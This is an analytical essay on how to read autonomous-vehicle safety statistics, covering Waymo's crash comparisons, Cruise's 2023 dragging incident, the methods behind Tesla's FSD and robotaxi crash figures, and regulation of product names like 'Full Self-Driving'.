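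Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were in 2.82 police-reported two-vehicle crashes per million miles. If one of the two drivers is to blame in each crash, then by a rough calculation, a driver who caused no crashes but never escaped another driver's mistake would be in half as many, or 1.41 per million miles. Waymo's cars were in 1.02, including the crashes they caused.

Waymo's cars must therefore have caused few crashes and avoided some that other people would have caused. A human driver could not match their record just by staying sober. Careful human drivers also avoid some crashes that other people would have caused, so the calculation doesn't prove that Waymo does better than they do. It also leaves out the school bus violations, because it covers only crashes.

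Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes reported from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, a pickup truck went out of control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Teoh and colleagues likewise judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they studied.

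### Empty cars, slow streets and new software

Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If all 64 cars had been occupied and the rate for occupied cars had held, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. That would reduce Waymo's advantage on this measure from about 75 per cent to 66 per cent.

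Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to everyone, inside and outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82 per cent, so empty seats are unlikely to explain much of the result.

Differences in the roads are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the latter. A fleet that keeps to slower streets will injure fewer people even if it drives no better. Waymo's adjustment for location corrects for part of this difference, since slow streets tend to be close together, but it does not compare individual streets. Night driving may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and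 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore do more of its driving at a dangerous time, but nobody can correct for this without data on human mileage by time of day.

The comparison also excludes some driving conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it cannot show whether Waymo drives well on freeways, where the company says it has driven only limited miles.

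Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It correctly explains that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It also says that newer miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly. Almost four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came after the Kusano study ended. But the total still includes miles driven by software no longer in use, including the faulty release that drove cars past stopped school buses in 2025.

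Waymo relies on its safety case for decisions about new software, and it says the crash figures are not meant to establish whether a release is safe enough. This is the right way to use the figures, because they are a check on whether earlier release decisions turned out well. So far, most of those decisions seem to have turned out well.

### Other cities and other companies

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than human drivers', but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles to June 2026, so the early figure was probably due to chance.

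*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how much weight an insurer should give this record in a city where Waymo has just started operating. Credibility weighting means combining a company's own record with a general rate, and giving the record more weight as relevant evidence builds up. In a snowy city, for example, an insurer might start by giving Waymo's record elsewhere a weight of 30 per cent. It would then assume a cut of about 25 per cent in injury crashes instead of 82 per cent, and revise that figure as Waymo drove more miles there.

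Waymo's crash record is almost no evidence about other companies' cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The result shows that Level 4 systems can differ enormously. It does not show that Waymo's rivals are dangerous, because nobody runs a large robotaxi service with this software.

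### The problem of counting deaths

Deaths matter most, but they are rare. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a commonly used figure for American roads, human drivers would average about 0.7 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in the Kusano study. A fleet with the same death rate would have about an even chance of driving that far without a death.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the human one, a fleet would need to drive without a death over a distance in which three would be expected at the human rate. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million, or 250 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which gives a range of about 214 to 273 million miles.

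Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so at most three of the crashes it has confirmed by police report were fatal.

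The usual calculation also compares the national rate of deaths per mile driven with Waymo's count of every crash that one of its cars is in. Teoh and colleagues provide a better match for Waymo's count. Human drivers in their study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

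If Waymo's cars were in one fatal crash, the chance of doing so well by luck would be about 2 per cent, rising to 6 per cent with two and 15 per cent with three. The record on deaths is encouraging but not yet conclusive. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and that it will add fatal crashes to the comparison later. For now it cites its study of fatal crashes in Chandler, in which its software avoided most of the simulated collisions.

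Even a correct count shows little about who was at fault. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A fair comparison has to include such a death, since human drivers are also in crashes they did not start. But with totals this small, one or two crashes that others started could make a safe fleet look as deadly as an average one.

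### Is less harm enough?

If the figures are right and Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, some people would consider that sufficient reason to allow them. In 2017 a German government ethics commission on automated driving said automated systems should be licensed only if they promised to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks".

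RAND goes further and argues for putting self-driving cars on the road early. Its researchers modelled the effects of introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers soon, and compared them with the effects of waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, deploying earlier prevented more harm. For example, if human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 50 people over five years if they replaced all human driving, while waiting those five years would save none of them.

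RAND's argument is weaker if a scandal over the early cars could delay safer ones. Suppose cars that are 90 per cent safer would be ready at the end of those five years, but such a scandal puts people off and delays the change by a year. If people drive themselves in the meantime, the delay leads to 90 more deaths, which is more than the number of lives the early start saved. The argument therefore works best for a company whose cars are already much safer than human drivers, as Waymo's are, on present evidence, on the city streets it serves. It is much weaker for a company whose cars are only slightly safer, or that cannot yet show whether they are safer.

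Total harm also depends on how much the cars are driven. Waymo argues that its service could increase the number of crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80 per cent. That threshold is too low if robotaxis replace trips that people would have made by car. Robotaxis have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they could drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace before they caused more injury crashes. The threshold is too high if robotaxis replace bus trips and the buses still run, because every robotaxi mile then adds some risk. Regulators therefore need to know how passengers would otherwise have travelled.

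A lower total could also hide harm to a particular group. The German commission said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Someone who never uses a robotaxi could still be hit by one, so the figures for people outside the cars matter as much as the total. On Waymo's count, injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, by between 82 and 93 per cent for each group. Teoh and colleagues could not confirm this for cyclists. They found a slightly higher rate than for human drivers, but they had only three crashes to go on, and the true rate could have been anything from about 60 per cent lower to almost four times as high.

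People in cars behind a Waymo seem to benefit least. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, and in most of them another driver hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

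Waymo's fleet therefore differs from the hypothetical one in Koopman and Widen's example, which other drivers hit from behind unusually often. By these figures, no group faces more danger than before, so the objection about who bears the risk is weak against Waymo's average record, though it still applies to particular faults, such as the one at school buses.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, made similar claims on much less evidence. In July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers", claiming that its driverless cars had been the main cause of 92 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers had.

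The claim rested on Cruise's first million driverless miles. In September the company published a more careful comparison, reporting 65 per cent fewer collisions than a benchmark that Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan had developed from human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Those drivers were a good comparison because they did the same work in the same city. But a million miles is a very short distance for judging serious harm. By Waymo's current benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have an almost even chance of having none.

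Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because the company had not released suitable mileage figures. They judged that its cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 9 of the 41 driverless crashes they considered reportable.

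On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Hardly any careful driver would have moved the car before finding out where she was, but in a crash database this is one collision with a serious injury, started by a human driver.

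Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had not fully disclosed the dragging to regulators, and it later accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash in full. Within days of the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the United States. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

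## Tesla's safety figures and product names

Tesla's best-known crash figures come from cars whose owners are driving with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, whereas Waymo's come from cars with nobody behind the wheel. FSD is a Level 2 feature that can steer, brake, change lanes and make turns on most roads while the owner supervises. Tesla now claims nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than human drivers have, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. Tesla claimed ten times fewer in July 2025 and seven times fewer that November.

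### Airbags and tow trucks

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD on in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over just before impact.

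To calculate the human figure, Tesla divides all miles driven on American roads by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla earlier reported an American average of one crash about every 702,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). The February figure for FSD is about seven and a half times that distance.

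This comparison counts airbag crashes for Tesla but tow-away crashes for human drivers. Many cars are towed even though their airbags never fired, and the human total even includes cars that were driven away from crashes in which only the other car was towed. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the ten-times claim for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell to about three times. Tesla still uses the tow-away baseline, so a similar correction would reduce its seven-times claim to a little over two times and its nine-times claim to about three.

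Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure does not mean FSD is three times safer than an average driver, partly because Teslas are newer than most cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old, so many of the human-driven cars in the comparison lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which most manufacturers now offer.

Tesla also publishes separate figures for highways and other roads, but the federal data are not divided this way. Tesla therefore split the American average in the proportions it had found among its own manually driven cars, so its American average for city streets is based partly on Tesla drivers.

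### The effect of road mix

Crashes are much more common per mile in cities than on highways, so a driving system can look safe because people use it mostly on highways. Suppose human drivers crash 0.2 times per million highway miles and once per million city miles, and drive equal miles on each. Their overall rate is 0.6 crashes per million miles. If a system is exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road, but 90 per cent of its miles are on highways, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, less than half the human rate.

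This problem was acute in Tesla's headline figure until November 2025, because the figure combined FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways. Tesla then began publishing figures for FSD alone, as Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) describes.

Tesla's *Article 39* provides much better data. This online dossier, named after the provision under which Tesla sought European approval for FSD, compares North American Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves, separately for four types of road. The figures below cover January to October 2025, and the manually driven group includes only cars with modern safety features.

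| Road type | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.38 | 0.76 | 22% | 33% |
| Local street | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |

Across all roads, the manually driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as cars using FSD. If owners had used FSD on the same mix of roads as they drove manually, the ratio would have been 1.9. Both ratios are far below the seven or nine in Tesla's advertising.

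The dossier also covers old Teslas without the safety features, which Tesla uses to represent the average American car. They had 5.9 times as many major collisions per mile as cars on FSD. But they also had 2.3 times as many as modern Teslas with a person driving, so much of that gap exists even without FSD.

These differences rest on 382 crashes with FSD and more than 12,000 without it, so chance can't explain them, but the way owners choose when to use FSD might. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If half of the miles people drive on local streets are easy, with 0.5 major collisions per million, and half are hard, with 1.5, the average is 1, as in the table. If nine in ten of the miles driven with FSD are easy, a system exactly as safe as human drivers would average 0.6, which also matches the table. Nobody has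 published data showing that owners are this selective, but Reuters cites research in which drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic.

### What the critics get right

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman lists more than a dozen flaws in the November 2025 figures and concludes that they show nothing useful about how safe FSD is in practice. He objects to the old cars in the baseline, the tow-truck crashes and the vague definition of a highway. Using Tesla's highway figures, he calculates that FSD's advantage over a modern Tesla without it would be at most 1.8 times, if the analysis were sound.

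Koopman also points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Missing data is a serious problem when Tesla compares its crash figures with federal records, which do not depend on a working transmitter. It matters less when Tesla compares its cars with each other, since the data can go missing whether or not FSD was on.

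Tesla's five-second rule, which counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, is harder to defend. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver assistance system switching off. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and switches off ten seconds before the impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. This lowers the crash rate for FSD and raises the rate for manual driving, which Tesla compares it with.

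The European dossier addresses some of Koopman's objections. It compares similar cars, and Tesla spent several months checking the collision data with the Dutch authority RDW. The dossier is reasonable evidence that Teslas with a supervising owner do not crash much more often with FSD on than off, but whether FSD makes them safer remains uncertain.

Some of Tesla's critics make the opposite mistake. Motorhead argues that FSD has got worse because city-street crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 186 per cent in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven away from highways grew from 36 to 42 per cent. At the invented crash rates used above, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 10 per cent without any change in the driving. The trend deserves attention, but a proper test would compare city crashes with city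 miles.

### A driver and a machine together

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show how safely FSD drives by itself. If the software makes a mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a major collision, and owners catch 499 of every 500 such mistakes, there is one major collision every 5 million miles. Software that makes such a mistake every million miles, with owners who catch four out of five, produces the same figure. Without the owners, the first system would have major collisions a hundred times as often as the second.

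Tesla accepts this in its European dossier. It lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rate, and argues that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise its design. This is a fair argument for approving a driver assistance system, but it means the same collision rate cannot support a claim about cars with no driver.

Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training the software told Reuters about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos, and employees who review problems will see many problems. But if the accounts are right, Tesla counted those drives as safe miles in its statistics.

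The dossier's fixed-route tests come closer to measuring the system itself. In six European cities, Tesla ran FSD repeatedly past chosen traffic lights, crossings and roundabouts and recorded whether it handled each correctly. It passed 99.7 per cent of the tests at crosswalks, 99.2 per cent at intersections and 98.9 per cent at roundabouts, and Tesla reported no event that it considered safety-critical. These are good results for a supervised system. But failing at one intersection in 125 would mean about one failure every six trips for a car that crosses 20 intersections on a typical city trip. Many failures may be trivial, such as hesitating too long, but a company that wanted to remove the driver would still need to show what happens after each one.

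Tesla's other European evidence is more limited. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collision caused by FSD's performance. At the rate for modern Teslas in North America, people driving manually would have had about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so they would probably have had none either. EVwire, which covers the electric vehicle industry, reports a more recent European figure of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres. That figure was 5.2 times at 65 million kilometres and could well change again.

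### Tesla's driverless cars in Texas

Tesla runs some cars without a driver, and the record of those cars is the relevant one for its claims of autonomy. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene, while others watched remotely. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from the cars on 22 January 2026, and by April it was expanding to Dallas and Houston. Elon Musk said that January that the company had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters found in May that it had about 50 in Austin, some still with monitors, and that its Bay Area service used human drivers.

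Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers, which made the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. This comparison is as skewed against Tesla as Tesla's own is in its favor. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, while companies have had to report even slight contacts involving driverless cars to NHTSA. However, a monitor was on board during these miles and may have prevented further crashes.

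By the end of September 2026, the cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles and been in 24 reported crashes, according to Motorhead. At least one crash sent someone to hospital. There were three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Mileage probably grew too, but without monthly figures nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the crash rate rose. Two million miles, like Cruise's first million, is too short a distance for judging serious harm.

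Five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since the monitors began to leave, happened while a remote employee was driving the car. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five of its crashes. Some of the nearly 2 million miles may therefore have been driven remotely by a person, and Tesla does not appear to have published how many. This is a milder form of the problem with the supervised figures.

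On 3 September Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes by the small fleet in the first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in trials with a test driver.

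### Open investigations and withheld details

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's equipment and certification paperwork on the day the car launched. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how Tesla certified a car without mirrors or a brake pedal, and how far the company relied on deciding that some federal standards did not apply.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition that includes three videos and alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this a probe, but so far NHTSA is only deciding whether to grant the petition.

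How fast FSD drives is partly a design choice. In Europe, Tesla asked for permission to let supervised FSD exceed the speed limit it detects to keep up with traffic. It supported the request with 708 samples of FSD driving above the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it. This is evidence that FSD drives like other people, but not that it drives legally or carefully. Matching other drivers' speed may be harmless on a motorway but unsafe outside a school at drop-off time.

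NHTSA has older investigations into Tesla's supervised systems, FSD and Autopilot, and Reuters counted four open in May 2026. One covers dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and another covers crashes in fog, sun glare and similar conditions.

Outsiders can check little of this. In a letter to NHTSA, two Democratic senators complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reported crashes as confidential business information (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem in November. Federal records showed that Autopilot or FSD was on in each crash, but redactions limited what the public could learn. Tesla has not withheld everything, since Motorhead quoted the accounts of the robotaxi crashes.

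### California's case against two names

California forbids licensed carmakers and dealers to use untrue or misleading statements in advertising. In 2022 the state's DMV accused Tesla of breaking this rule by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. Cars with these features needed constant supervision, so in the DMV's view Tesla was selling driver assistance as self-driving.

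Tesla replied that it told customers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the Constitution protected its speech. Tesla's customer page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* does state that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". But buyers see the name before the warning, and Tesla's surveys in the *Benavides* case showed that many consumers took "Autopilot" literally.

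Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. According to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*, Cox found that both names had misled consumers for years, and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to sell cars in California and to build them at its Fremont factory. The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), but decided not to stop production. It set a 30-day sales suspension but delayed it for 90 days so that Tesla could comply or appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025).

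The suspension never took effect. In 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had taken the required action. Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving", now followed by "(Supervised)". This is an improvement because buyers can now see that somebody has to watch the car, but the words "Full Self-Driving" still describe a car that does not need watching.

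### "Drives itself" and "drives well"

A company can mislead people by claiming that a car drives itself when it needs a supervisor, or that it drives better than it does. The DMV's case was about the claim that a car drives itself, so Cox did not have to decide how often Teslas crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also concentrates on claims of autonomy. It allows the minister to reserve words and symbols for authorised self-driving cars, and makes it an offence to use them in marketing any other car. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. A company could commit this second offence without using a reserved word, and adding "supervised" would not protect it if the advertisement as a whole was still likely to confuse people. Neither offence is aimed at inflated crash statistics for a car whose system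 the company openly describes as driver assistance, so general consumer law would have to deal with those.

China went somewhat further in April 2025, after a fatal crash in March involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance. Its industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, which covers claims about quality as well as autonomy. The ban on terms is much easier to enforce than the ban on exaggeration, because officials need data to judge a safety claim.

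In the United States, nobody has yet examined Tesla's safety ratios as Cox examined its product names. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and the commission declined to comment. It had taken no enforcement action against Tesla by May 2026.

This gap matters because an exaggerated claim about how well a car drives itself can lead a driver to stop paying attention, just as a false claim of autonomy can. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, allow people to "text and drive, essentially". Tesla had not done so six months later. But an owner who believes that FSD is several times safer than a human has a reason to text anyway, even though the statistics come from owners who were supposed to be watching the road.

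Regulators could make safety claims easier to check without deciding how safe FSD is. The two senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, the types of road, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. Under that rule, anyone could have seen in July 2025 that Tesla's ten-times claim compared crashes in which airbags deployed with crashes in which a vehicle was towed.
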